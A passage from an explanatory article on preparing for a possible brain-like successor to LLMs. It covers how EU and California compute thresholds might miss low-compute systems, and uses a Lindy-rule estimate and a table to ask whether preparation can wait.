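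Byrnes wants people to work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and on test protocols for brain-like AI while that kind of AI still looks irrelevant. Toby Ord, writing for Forethought, recommends that some people hedge against an early arrival of transformative AI while others take on projects that need years to produce results, such as training researchers or founding a field. He notes that Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance ten years ago, and that it now has hundreds of practitioners.

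### What compute thresholds would miss

Some laws use training computation to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's law on frontier models applies above 10^26. These thresholds work well when more computation is the main route to dangerous abilities.

Byrnes guesses that a brain-like system could reach human level with a thousandth of the computation that trained GPT-4, which was about 2 × 10^25 operations. That would be about 2 × 10^22 operations, or 1/500 of the EU's threshold and 1/5,000 of California's. About 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do that much computation in two weeks. He expects tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford to train such a system once the method was known.

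His figure is a guess about an algorithm nobody has found. If his commenter is right, the first version would be inefficient and need a large cluster. The thresholds would then probably apply to its developer, but they would not apply to groups that later reproduced it with less computation. The EU can also designate a model as a systemic risk for other reasons, including its abilities, but officials would first have to find out it existed.

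### Whether a long wait justifies delay

Someone who expects a long wait may prefer to prepare later, when the method is clearer. Under the Lindy rule, counting from the transformer, the median wait for the next idea of that size is nine years, but there is a 25% chance that it arrives within three.

Suppose preparation takes three years. The table shows the chance that the new method has its effect before people are ready, depending on when they start preparing and how long developers need to put the idea to use.

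| Preparation starts | One year from idea to impact | Five years from idea to impact |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 18% | 0% |
| In three years, whatever happens | 36% | 10% |
| When somebody finds the idea | 100% | 0% |

If the next idea takes five years to have an effect, as the transformer did, people can safely wait for the discovery before they start preparing, but that plan fails if the idea takes only one year. The case for waiting therefore depends less on how long the discovery is expected to take than on the delay after it, and Alexander's argument implies that this delay has shortened.

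With a one-year delay, starting now instead of in three years lowers the chance of being unready by about 18 percentage points. Starting now is worthwhile if being unready would be more than about six times as bad as starting early. A more sceptical prior, which doubles the median wait to about 19 years, reduces the difference to 11 points and raises the ratio to about nine. Ord compares officials who ignore such odds to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

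This calculation assumes that early preparation will still be useful when the new method arrives. That is a fair assumption for security, skilled institutions and tests of dangerous abilities, but much less reliable for tools that fit only one design. People who expect something to replace LLMs therefore have a good reason to put off some of the work on those tools, but not the other preparation.
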